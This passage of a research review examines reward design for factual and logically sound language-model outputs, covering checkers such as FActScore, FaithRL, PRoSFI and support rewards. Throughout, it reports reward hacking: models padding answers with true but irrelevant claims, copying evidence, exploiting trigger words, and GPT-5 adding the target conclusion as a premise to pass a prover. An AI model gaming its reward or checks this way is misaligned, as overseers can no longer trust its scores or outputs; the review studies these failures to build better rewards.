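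*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes an all-or-nothing rule that doesn't need such a list. The reward is 1 if retrieved documents support everything in the response, and 0 otherwise. Adding true statements can no longer make up for a false one, and each extra statement risks losing the whole reward. The safest way to earn the reward is to say very little, so the scheme relies on a second term, a penalty for drifting from the original model, to preserve the correct answers that model already gave.

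### Inflated scores in practice

Researchers knew about this weakness before they used such scores as rewards. FActScore, a popular measure of factuality, splits a text into claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that Biden is a human.

They also fine-tuned models to write this way. Ordinary biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 54.0%, while those by a version trained on uninformative examples scored 83.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same training. In another test, they made about half of the supported claims in some biographies false, then added filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

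Jiang and colleagues' remedy keeps only claims that don't repeat one another, and gives more weight to claims that would surprise someone who knew only truisms such as "this person exists". With this filter, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the uninformative ones 36.2%, and GPT-2's 0.68%. But an irrelevant fact can also be surprising, so catching it requires a separate relevance check, which they offer as an option. They taught the models to write filler from handwritten examples, so their experiment doesn't show how readily a model would learn to write it from a reward alone.

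Rewards designed for training have the same weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, whose reward depends on the numbers of supported and total claims, plus a relevance term. That term contributes so little that a true but irrelevant claim raises the reward as much as a relevant one. The study found a different fault in KnowRL's reward, whose factual term gave no signal on open-ended questions because it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and these questions don't come with one. When the study scored every method's responses with every method's reward, adjusting for length, the rewards disagreed with one another and with the standard benchmarks.

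### Omission and irrelevance in long answers

The best evidence on omission comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), in which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason and then write a long factual answer. They rewarded only the answer, not the reasoning trace, so the results concern rewarded text in general.

Before any reinforcement learning, the model was trained on whichever of ten sampled responses to each question had the highest precision (the share of claims that were supported). This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per response fell by about a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5.

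For the next stage they designed a reward with three terms. If an answer makes $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

The first term is close to the share of supported claims. The added 1 avoids division by zero and lowers the score of very short answers, since one true claim alone earns 0.5 and fifty earn 0.98. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before. In the third term, $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

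Chen and colleagues added the detail term to prevent omission, but it also rewards padding. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney about whom few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, another language model, judged an answer better than the original model's.

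| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

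The precision and detail reward has the highest precision and the second-most supported claims, but the lowest win rate. When the team looked at the answers, they found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward instead raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

The relevance term relies on a language model to compare whole answers, which is the sort of judgment partial checking was meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues also evaluated everything with automatic tools and no human readers, although they used different judges for training and testing.

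### Training against checkers with known faults

In ordinary text, it is hard to measure how much of a model's output is padding. Arunkumar and colleagues could measure it exactly because a program can list every minimal sufficient reason for each decision under their access-control rules. The model received a request, the rules and the decision, and explained the decision in a few sentences. Explaining a given decision differs from reasoning toward an answer, but the incentives are similar.

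Their true reward is an F1 score. Precision is the fraction of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the fraction of features the explanation cites from the minimal sufficient reason it covers best. The team subtracted penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

In the example of the guest who sends a flagged file, either fact alone justifies the block. An explanation that cites only "the user is a guest" has a precision and recall of 1, so its F1 score is 1. An explanation that cites all ten features also has a recall of 1, but its precision is 2/10, so its F1 score is 0.33.

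The team then built seven degraded checkers, each with one fault that a real checker might have:

- The *outcome-only* checker looks at the stated decision and ignores the reasons.
- The *sufficiency* checker measures how far the cited features settle the decision.
- The *recall-only* checker uses recall without precision.
- The *noisy* checker randomly changes which features it counts as cited.
- The *coarse* checker can't distinguish features within a group, such as three different warnings about a file's contents.
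- The *outdated* checker is missing one of the rules.
- The *LLM judge* has Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, decide which features an explanation cites.

Each training run started from the same version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and lasted 150 steps against one checker. Training used 12 sets of rules, and the tests used 96 requests under four other sets.

Before this training, the model's true reward was 0.731. Two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the checker's score reached 0.940 on the test requests, while the true reward fell to 0.667. In the second, the true reward ended at 0.639. During training, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other.

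The sufficiency checker cannot penalize padding, because a set of features that already settles the decision still settles it when another feature is added. In one late example, the rules had blocked an intern's email containing personal data and login credentials. The explanation cited eight features, but only three mattered. The checker scored it 1.00, while its true reward was 0.55. The explanations had not become longer, so monitoring length alone would have missed the padding.

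The recall-only checker uses a different formula but led to the same behavior. Its score reached 0.974 while true reward fell to 0.692, and citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that models also exploit recall-based rewards when the checker is a rubric, a list of points that a good response should cover. The paper adds a precision reward that requires each part of a response to be necessary and correct.

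With the outcome-only checker, most training steps carried no signal, and the true reward drifted down to 0.714. The noisy checkers produced no padding, but the more error-prone ones also lowered the true reward. When the checker had a 5% chance of misreading each feature, the true reward still rose to 0.821. At 15% it fell to 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, and at 30% it fell to 0.641, about as low as with the sufficiency checker.

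The other faults mattered much less. Runs with the outdated checker ended at 0.875 and 0.840, and those with the coarse checker at 0.844 and 0.806. The team informally expected the model to exploit the LLM judge, because at the start of training it scored explanations at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. Instead, the run ended at 0.865, level with the exact reward, though this was only one run.

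### Auditing a checker before training

A checker's average error doesn't explain these results well. The outdated checker's scores were far too low, at about 0.62 and 0.46 by the end of training, yet the models it trained were nearly as good as those trained on the exact reward. GRPO compares responses with one another, so a checker does harm when it ranks them in the wrong order, not when it underrates them all equally.

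Arunkumar and colleagues therefore gave every checker the test described earlier for the outcome-only checker. The test measures how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, which they call the *selection error*.

Suppose the only minimal sufficient reason has four features. An explanation that cites only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a true reward of 0.67. One that cites all ten features has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, for a true reward of 0.57. The sufficiency checker gives the second explanation a perfect score and the first a lower one, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

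The audit also records whether a checker rates explanations too high or too low on average. The table gives the results for the rules used in training. (The outcome-only checker's selection error of 0.504, mentioned earlier, came from an audit on a single fixed set of rules.)

| Checker | Selection error | Average rating | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | Accurate | 0.838, 0.905 |
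| Sufficiency | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | Too low | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | Too low | 0.641 |
| Outdated | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | Slightly too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

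The team define a run's *damage* as the average final true reward of the exact runs minus that run's own. Damage was roughly proportional to $s \times u$, where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the fraction of training steps that carried any signal. The multiplier was 1.81 for checkers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

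Overrating has the larger multiplier because it did more harm per update. The sufficiency checker and the 15% noisy checker have nearly the same selection error and did nearly the same total damage, but the noisy runs updated the model at every step, while the sufficiency runs updated it at only 55% and 66% of steps. The greater harm per update makes sense if a model can find something that reliably earns too much credit and do more of it, which it can't do with random noise.

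The team fitted these multipliers after seeing the training results, so a close match on the same runs is a weak test. The audit also has to include the exploit among its test explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded texts, and the sufficiency checker would have looked much safer without them.

Gupta and Joshi caution more generally that most published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, while training changes the responses a checker sees. They cite a checker whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger. They conclude that a checker's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. An audit for selection error is more informative than an accuracy figure, but it is still done before training.

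### What replicated, and what did not

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second implementation of the training code. They varied the model, the amount of preliminary training, the numerical precision and the random seed, and recorded most of their predictions in advance.

The sufficiency checker again caused harm in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven, and models trained with it always cited more features than models trained on the exact reward. The recall-only checker caused more harm than the sufficiency checker in the one setting where the team compared them again (+0.122 against +0.083).

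The size of the harm did not replicate. The sufficiency checker originally caused harm of +0.218, while the ten new figures ranged from +0.017 to +0.096. The formula predicted +0.311 for the first new run, but the actual harm was +0.084. The team tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, but none accounted for the gap.

The exact reward raised the model from 0.731 to an average of 0.871, a gain of 0.140, while the sufficiency checker lowered it to an average of 0.653, a loss of 0.078. The original figure of 0.218 is the sum of the two, so about two thirds of it is the gain the model missed under the sufficiency checker, and a third is actual deterioration.

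One result suggests that a model has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the checker. With Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, the damage was +0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it rose to +0.087 after longer preliminary training. Longer preliminary training made no clear difference for Qwen3-4B, however, so damage doesn't simply rise with ability.

The team also tested the trained models on real access policies that weren't used in training. The model trained on the sufficiency checker kept padding. It found 96.5% of the relevant features, with a precision of 70.2%. Its average F1 of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. F1 can favor padding when a policy has few features to choose from. If two of three features make up the reason, citing all three scores 0.80, while citing only one of those two scores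 0.67. Reporting precision and recall separately reveals the padding.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about faulty checkers. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, scored each program by the share of tests it passed, and deliberately corrupted the rewards. With a clean checker, the model scored 0.890 late in training. When they inverted the results for a random 20% of groups, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30% it fell by about 2 points. These are averages over a few runs, and at 20% the uncertainty range extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

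The arithmetic of GRPO explains this tolerance. If the checker turns every reward $r$ in a group into $1-r$, each advantage $A$ becomes $-A$. If this happens to a random fraction $p$ of groups, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% that is $0.6A$, and at 30% it is $0.4A$. The training signal gets weaker, but on average it still points in the right direction. The errors also change every time the model returns to a question, so they give it no pattern to learn.

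The result depends on inverting whole groups. Plesner and colleagues also inverted the results of a random 10% of individual responses, which changes the ranking within a group. The best score was then 0.864, compared with 0.900 with a clean checker. The noise in the access-control experiment was heavier than its stated percentages because the checker could misread any of ten features. A 15% chance of misreading each feature corrupts about 80% of explanations.

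A checker that rewards padding too much does so every time, so more samples don't average out the error. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't cover persistent errors like this. They also trained against two language-model judges that predicted which tests a program would pass, and one of these runs may show the problem. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. The best score with a 30-billion-parameter judge was 0.871.

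Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested exploitable checker errors by training models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their responses with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

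The difference depends on whether the word tends to appear in good or bad responses. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the word would have under a perfect checker. If it is positive, rewarding the word also reinforces some good responses, and training tends to stall. If it is negative and the word is already common, training reinforces bad responses and performance collapses.

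The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models turned out. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. The team then narrowed it to accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer. The new checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed them in the same direction.

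The experiment did not test padding with true statements, but the same distinction should apply. If a model adds extra facts mostly on subjects it has learned well, padding will tend to appear in good answers, and rewarding it may do little harm beyond stalling training. If the model pads when it lacks relevant information, as in the answer about Leon Wildes, the reward will reinforce its weakest answers.

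Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect checker on some of the steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing what the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. An occasional exact check on the final answer might likewise protect a model's accuracy without removing the padding.

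## Crediting only the facts an answer needs

Gui and colleagues designed FaithRL to reward a true sentence only if the answer depends on it. A fact-checking reward would credit "the head office is in Leeds" for being true, even if the answer didn't depend on it. In FaithRL, every training question comes with an *evidence set*, the smallest set of facts that leads to the correct answer. A judge compares each sentence of the trace with that set instead of with an encyclopaedia.

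FaithRL gets its evidence sets from its training data, MuSiQue, a collection of multi-hop questions, which take several linked lookups to answer. Each question is built from simpler ones, and the dataset includes these with their answers. In one of the paper's examples, the simpler questions are who wrote "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" (Freddie Mercury) and when that person died (1991). A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrites these questions and answers as two plain statements, which become the evidence set.

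The same model then serves as the judge during training. It reads one sentence of the trace alongside the evidence set and outputs 1 if the evidence fully supports the sentence, and 0 otherwise. A sentence that gets a 1 is called *backed*. The model is instructed to ignore outside knowledge and to give 0 to plans and restatements.

(*FaithRL* is also the name of a different method, in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, which scores sentences with a process reward model. Everything below concerns the version by Gui and colleagues.)

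### Scaling the advantage of each step

GRPO first gives the whole response an advantage $A$, based only on its answer. FaithRL then multiplies $A$ by a factor $M$ for each step. If $V$ is the judge's verdict on the step, 1 or 0, then

$$M = \begin{cases} V + \alpha(1-V) & \text{if } A > 0 \\ (1-V) + \alpha V & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The setting $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule does nothing. At 0, the value in the main experiments, only backed steps get credit in a good response, and only unbacked steps get blamed in a bad one.

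Suppose the question is when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, and the trace has four steps. The last column shows what FSPO would assign if the documents confirmed the first three steps and contradicted the fourth.

| Step | Verdict | FaithRL, $A = +1.2$ | FaithRL, $A = -1.2$ | FSPO, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mercury wrote the song. | 1 | +1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Queen released it in 1979. | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
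| Mercury died in 1991. | 1 | +1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| He was 50 when he died. | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

FSPO always rewards the remark about 1979, whereas FaithRL never does. But FaithRL treats that remark exactly like the false one about Mercury's age (he was 45). It penalizes neither when the response does well, so it discourages padding only when the response does badly.

The rule also scores each sentence separately, so it can't detect a missing fact. A trace with one backed sentence naming Mercury, followed by a guess of 1991, still gets full credit for the backed sentence. The step rule therefore measures something like precision, while recall is left to the reward for the answer.

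### The answer-level reward and the score it maximizes

That reward depends on how accurate the model was before training. Let $x_0$ be the share of questions the untrained model answers correctly and $y_0$ the share it gets wrong. A correct answer scores $y_0$, a wrong one scores $-x_0$, and refusing a question that has an answer scores 0. If the documents provided don't contain an answer, refusing counts as correct.

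Qwen2.5-7B starts at 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong on MuSiQue. At those rates, attempting an answerable question under FaithRL raises the expected reward only if the model's chance of being right is above 59.2/(59.2 + 16.3), or 78%. The threshold is two thirds for KnowRL and one half for TruthRL, so FaithRL discourages guessing more than either does.

Gui and colleagues measure success with the *truthful helpfulness score*, or THS. If $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training,

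$$\text{THS} = x_1 - \frac{x_0}{y_0}\,y_1$$

The untrained model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averages 67.8% correct and 16.2% wrong answers over the three test sets, so each percentage point of wrong answers cancels about 4.2 points of correct ones.

The test sets are versions of MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA in which half the score comes from unanswerable questions. The table shows averages over the three sets, and all values except THS are percentages.

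| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Wrong | THS | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Wrong | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 62.3 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Plain GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 80.7 | 16.1 | 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 82.2 | 9.3 | 43.3 | 81.2 | 13.1 | 54.4 |
| FSPO | 66.0 | 18.3 | −10.6 | 73.0 | 11.8 | 48.8 |
| KnowRL | 75.8 | 20.1 | −8.3 | 78.7 | 17.7 | 42.4 |
| FaithRL | 82.4 | 7.3 | 51.8 | 84.3 | 9.8 | 64.2 |

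FaithRL has the highest THS on both models, but there is reason to discount the size of its lead because it trains on that score and its rivals do not. Its average reward is $y_0 x_1 - x_0 y_1$, which is THS multiplied by $y_0$. With Qwen, plain GRPO gets slightly more answers right, and FaithRL's 29-point lead comes entirely from its lower share of wrong answers.

Gui and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves. They used FSPO's published code with a different batch size, and rebuilt KnowRL's reward with equal weights on its three parts. FSPO slightly beats plain GRPO with Llama but falls below the untrained model with Qwen, which suggests that the methods' ranking depends a good deal on the model or the settings.

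The paper reports answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which is more informative. These are averages of its figures over the three test sets, in per cent:

| Model and training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain GRPO | 78.2 | 16.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 73.3 | 9.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen, FaithRL | 70.7 | 8.7 | 94.1 |
| Llama, plain GRPO | 80.2 | 13.3 | 81.1 |
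| Llama, TruthRL | 78.8 | 9.7 | 83.5 |
| Llama, FaithRL | 77.0 | 11.3 | 91.7 |

When a question has an answer, FaithRL finds it less often than plain GRPO or TruthRL does. Nearly all of its advantage over TruthRL is in the last column.

Refusing these questions properly takes some reasoning. For two of the test sets, Gui and colleagues made each question unanswerable by deleting a document from the middle or end of its chain, then discarded the question if Qwen still answered it correctly in any of 32 attempts. The remaining documents look relevant, so the model has to notice that a link is missing. But a model that had only become more cautious would also refuse more of these questions, and it would get fewer answerable ones right, as FaithRL's models did compared with plain GRPO.

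### What the step rule adds

During FaithRL training on MuSiQue, the share of backed steps in Qwen's traces rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It hardly changed under plain GRPO or TruthRL. Step counts on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, suggest that the increase came mainly from dropping unbacked steps. FaithRL's model wrote 2.7 backed and 1.0 unbacked steps per problem, compared with 2.9 and 1.4 for plain GRPO.

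Shorter reasoning apparently worked better on GSM8K, where FaithRL's model solved 86.9% of the problems and plain GRPO's solved 72.3%. Both models had trained only on MuSiQue. The comparison leaves out Qwen before this training, so part of the gap may exist because plain GRPO made Qwen worse at arithmetic.

Gui and colleagues also trained Qwen with each half of FaithRL alone:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | THS |
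|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% | 22.5 |
| Step rule only | 77.8% | 12.0% | 27.5 |
| Answer-level reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% | 43.0 |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% | 51.8 |

The answer-level reward, which ignores the trace, adds 20.5 points by itself. The step rule adds 5.0 points and lowers the share of correct answers by the same amount. So most of FaithRL's gain over plain GRPO comes from a better rule for when to refuse.

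The step rule looks more useful when added to the answer-level reward, where it raises correct answers from 79.8% to 82.4% and lowers wrong ones from 8.8% to 7.3%. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.25, the share of correct answers is 79.8%, 79.5%, 80.4%, 81.1% and 82.4%. The differences are small and have no error bars, but a nearly steady rise is less likely to be chance than one good result. This is modest evidence that crediting needed facts helps a model reach the right answer, provided something else stops it from guessing.

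Too much weight on evidence can lower accuracy. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions from retrieved sources, varied the weight of its evidence reward from 0 to 1. The evidence score kept rising with the weight, from 58.7 to 86.2. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.1% at a weight of 0.5, then fell to 74.1% as the model started hedging.

### When the right facts give the wrong answer

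Gui and colleagues used MuSiQue to test their assumption that a trace with all the needed facts ends in the correct answer. The untrained Qwen model wrote 10,288 such traces, and 72.9% of them ended correctly. After FaithRL training, it wrote 15,392, and 91.2% ended correctly. The "more than 80%" given earlier is the average of these two percentages.

In more than a quarter of the untrained model's traces that contained all the needed facts, the answer was still wrong. This is about as direct a measurement of bad inference from good premises as these papers offer. The rise to 91.2% after training could mean that inference improved, but the two percentages cover different sets of questions. There is also no matching figure for plain GRPO, which might have produced the same rise.

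FaithRL also needs the evidence set to be unique. In the example of the guest who sends a flagged file, either fact alone is enough to reach the answer. If the annotation listed only the guest's status, a trace that correctly cited the flagged file would get no credit in a good response and the full penalty in a bad one. Also, few questions outside benchmarks come with a list of needed facts.

One substitute is to remove a fact and check how the answer is affected. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) trains a model to collect passages from a long document before answering. A second, fixed model then calculates how likely the known correct answer is with all the collected passages, and again with one left out. The more the likelihood drops, the more credit the missing passage gets.

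This reward does not use annotated evidence, but it outperformed a reward for overlap with annotated passages. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, Qwen3-30B scored 48.8% with this reward and 44.6% with the overlap reward. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.6% and 33.0%, respectively. MAVEN also rewards the model for discarding misleading passages and linking complementary ones, so the difference can't all be attributed to the deletion test.

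Redundant facts are a problem here too. If either of two passages is enough, removing one barely changes the likelihood, so the deletion test credits neither. Gao and Marttinen add a second term that credits a passage for its effect when the model adds it, so whichever comes first gets some credit. *Search-G1* (2026) uses a similar deletion test to decide when to reward a search. Both methods still need the correct answer in advance.

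### A backed step can still be a bad inference

The FaithRL judge checks whether the evidence supports a sentence. Gui and colleagues state that this tests attribution, not logical validity, and one of their example traces shows the difference.

The question is which song on Coolio's greatest hits album samples Stevie Wonder. According to the documents, "Gangsta's Paradise" samples Wonder, and the songs on the greatest hits album come mostly from three earlier albums, one of them also called *Gangsta's Paradise*. FaithRL's model concludes that the song must be on the greatest hits album. That doesn't follow, since the earlier album could have supplied other songs. But the answer matches the answer key, and the paper describes every step as a valid contribution. The model trained with plain GRPO refuses to answer, on the grounds that the documents never place the song on the greatest hits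 album. It gets no reward, although its reasoning is better, judged by the documents alone.

Multi-hop questions may be a poor test of improvements in inference. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had a language model criticize reasoning traces by ten models, then sorted more than 30,000 faulty steps by type. On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, at least 97% of the faults were mishandled evidence, such as an invented fact or a date attached to the wrong person. On two sets of questions from logic exams, at least 98% were faults of reasoning. The distinction is blurry because an inference that goes beyond the documents counts as an evidence fault. Even so, FaithRL was trained and tested on questions where models mostly get facts wrong, so its results provide little evidence about questions where models have the facts but draw the wrong conclusion.

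### Checking the inference itself with a solver

For some questions, a program can also check inferences. For example, the premises might be "every manager has access" and "Alex is not a manager", and the conclusion "Alex has no access". A logic solver can run the earlier test for joint sufficiency by adding the opposite of the conclusion to the premises and searching for a case in which all of them are true. The inference fails here because the solver finds a case in which Alex has access without being a manager.

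*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) builds this test into a reward called PRoSFI. After each step in ordinary English, the model writes a short record with the step's conclusion in logical notation, the earlier statements the step relies on, and the rule it applies. A prover checks each record. A response receives 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails, and 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the right format.

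They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, a set of artificial logic problems, and compared PRoSFI with a reward for the answer alone. They also tried having the model write full proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was sound. These are the results on the hard problems:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound reasoning |
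|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| Answer reward | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% |

The answer reward doubled the share of correct answers but left most of the reasoning unsound. PRoSFI improved the answers by less than two points and the reasoning by 54 points. The training problems had only two possible answers, true or false, which makes it easy to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The Lean version failed because a model this small could rarely write a proof that passed, and the proofs that did pass had little to do with its English reasoning.

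PRoSFI checks whether steps are valid, so a model can still pad its trace with valid deductions that the answer doesn't need. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) address this by sharing the credit for a correct answer among only the steps it depends on. Each step lists its dependencies, so a program can trace them back from the final answer. Like FaithRL, this method credits only the facts an answer needs, but it doesn't require an annotated evidence set, because the trace records which facts the conclusion depends on and a solver confirms that they are sufficient.

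On the hard ProverQA problems, Qwen3-8B reached 92.6% accuracy with the full method, and 90.2% of its steps passed the strictest check. Without the solver's step scores, accuracy was 90.3% and only 57.7% of steps passed. Without the backward tracing, accuracy was 89.6% and 85.7% of steps passed. Both parts helped, though again the steps improved far more than the answers. The solver still scores valid steps outside the chain, so padding still earns some reward, but less than before.

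*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets padding more directly. In its scheme, SPRING, a step earns credit only if it follows from the clues and does not already follow from earlier steps. Restating a clue or stating something true of every puzzle earns nothing. Removing the novelty condition lowered Qwen3-4B's solve rate on a set of logic-grid puzzles from 73.7% to 61.4% and lengthened its successful traces from 22 steps to 35.

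The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding only new steps, although the result looks like padding. The novelty term is the only part of SPRING that rewards individual good steps, so removing it leaves no reward for valid deductions. A fairer test would reward every valid step, new or not. A new deduction also isn't necessarily a needed one. The answer to a logic-grid puzzle is the whole grid, so almost any new deduction is progress, but a question about one person could lead to dozens of new deductions about other people that the answer doesn't need.

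All of this depends on translating English into logic correctly, and a solver can't check that. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them. When each model did both jobs in one pass, the team found no sign of systematic cheating, and the models usually admitted failure when they couldn't find a proof. When the team locked the translation first and asked for the proof separately, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts. In more than half of the cases the team classified, the added premise was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove.

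DeepSeek-R1 rarely did that, but it sometimes mistranslated. In one problem it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the language model checking the translations missed the error. Neither model was being trained against the prover. A model rewarded for every accepted proof would be more likely to learn such shortcuts.

PRoSFI and the method of Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this risk because their problems, unlike the sales question, come with the premises already in logical notation. A solver would reject "so the competitor caused the fall" as it stands, but would accept it if the trace added the premise that whenever a competitor opens and sales fall, the competitor is to blame. The inference would then be valid, but it would depend on a doubtful premise that the solver does not check.

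## Copied and empty sentences under a support reward

Many questions come with documents, even when nobody has listed the facts the answer needs. A search assistant answers from passages it retrieves, and a checker can compare each sentence of the answer with those passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the simplest reward of this kind. A small language model estimates the probability that the passages support a sentence, and the sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 0.5. The reward is the share of the answer's sentences that count as supported.

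The support reward and KnowRL's factual reward are both proportions, so a model can raise either one by padding or by leaving things out. A model can also raise the support reward by copying the evidence, which is already in the prompt.

### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages, and as self-written otherwise. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need answers of several sentences. The checker rejected 15.3% of the model's self-written sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. A copied sentence can still fail, since up to half of its words may be the model's own. Human annotators found a similar gap in RAGTruth, another collection of model answers, where 12.2% of self-written sentences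 and 1.9% of copied ones contained errors.

Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are self-written. Let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of each kind that the checker supports, and let $\rho = n_c/n$ be the copied share. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{n_a s_a + n_c s_c}{n} = (1-\rho)s_a + \rho s_c = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, $s_a$ is 0.847 and $s_c$ is 0.958, a gap of 0.111. If the model copies 40% of its sentences, the reward is 0.847 + 0.4 × 0.111, or about 0.891. If it copies 80%, the reward rises to 0.936, although its own sentences are no more reliable. The model would have to cut the error rate in its own sentences from 15.3% to 7.9% to get the same reward while copying 40%. Doubling the copying therefore raises the reward about as much as halving that error rate, and it is much easier to learn.

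The incentive to copy exists before any training. Among sampled answers to the same question, those that copied more tended to score higher, for every model and set of questions tested. Moving the five-word cutoff wouldn't remove this incentive, because the checker is also more likely to accept close paraphrases. In samples from two models, it accepted 91.4% of the self-written sentences most similar to a passage and 74.8% of the least similar.

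### Training on the support reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. The prompt told the model to answer in its own words, but the reward didn't enforce this or depend on whether the answer was correct. The table shows the ASQA results. "Copied" is the share of words inside verbatim matches, and "exact match" is the share of ASQA's known short answers that appear in the response. The vacuous column is explained below.

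| Training | Reward | Exact match | Copied | Refusals | Vacuous | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5% | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 73.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 13.7 |
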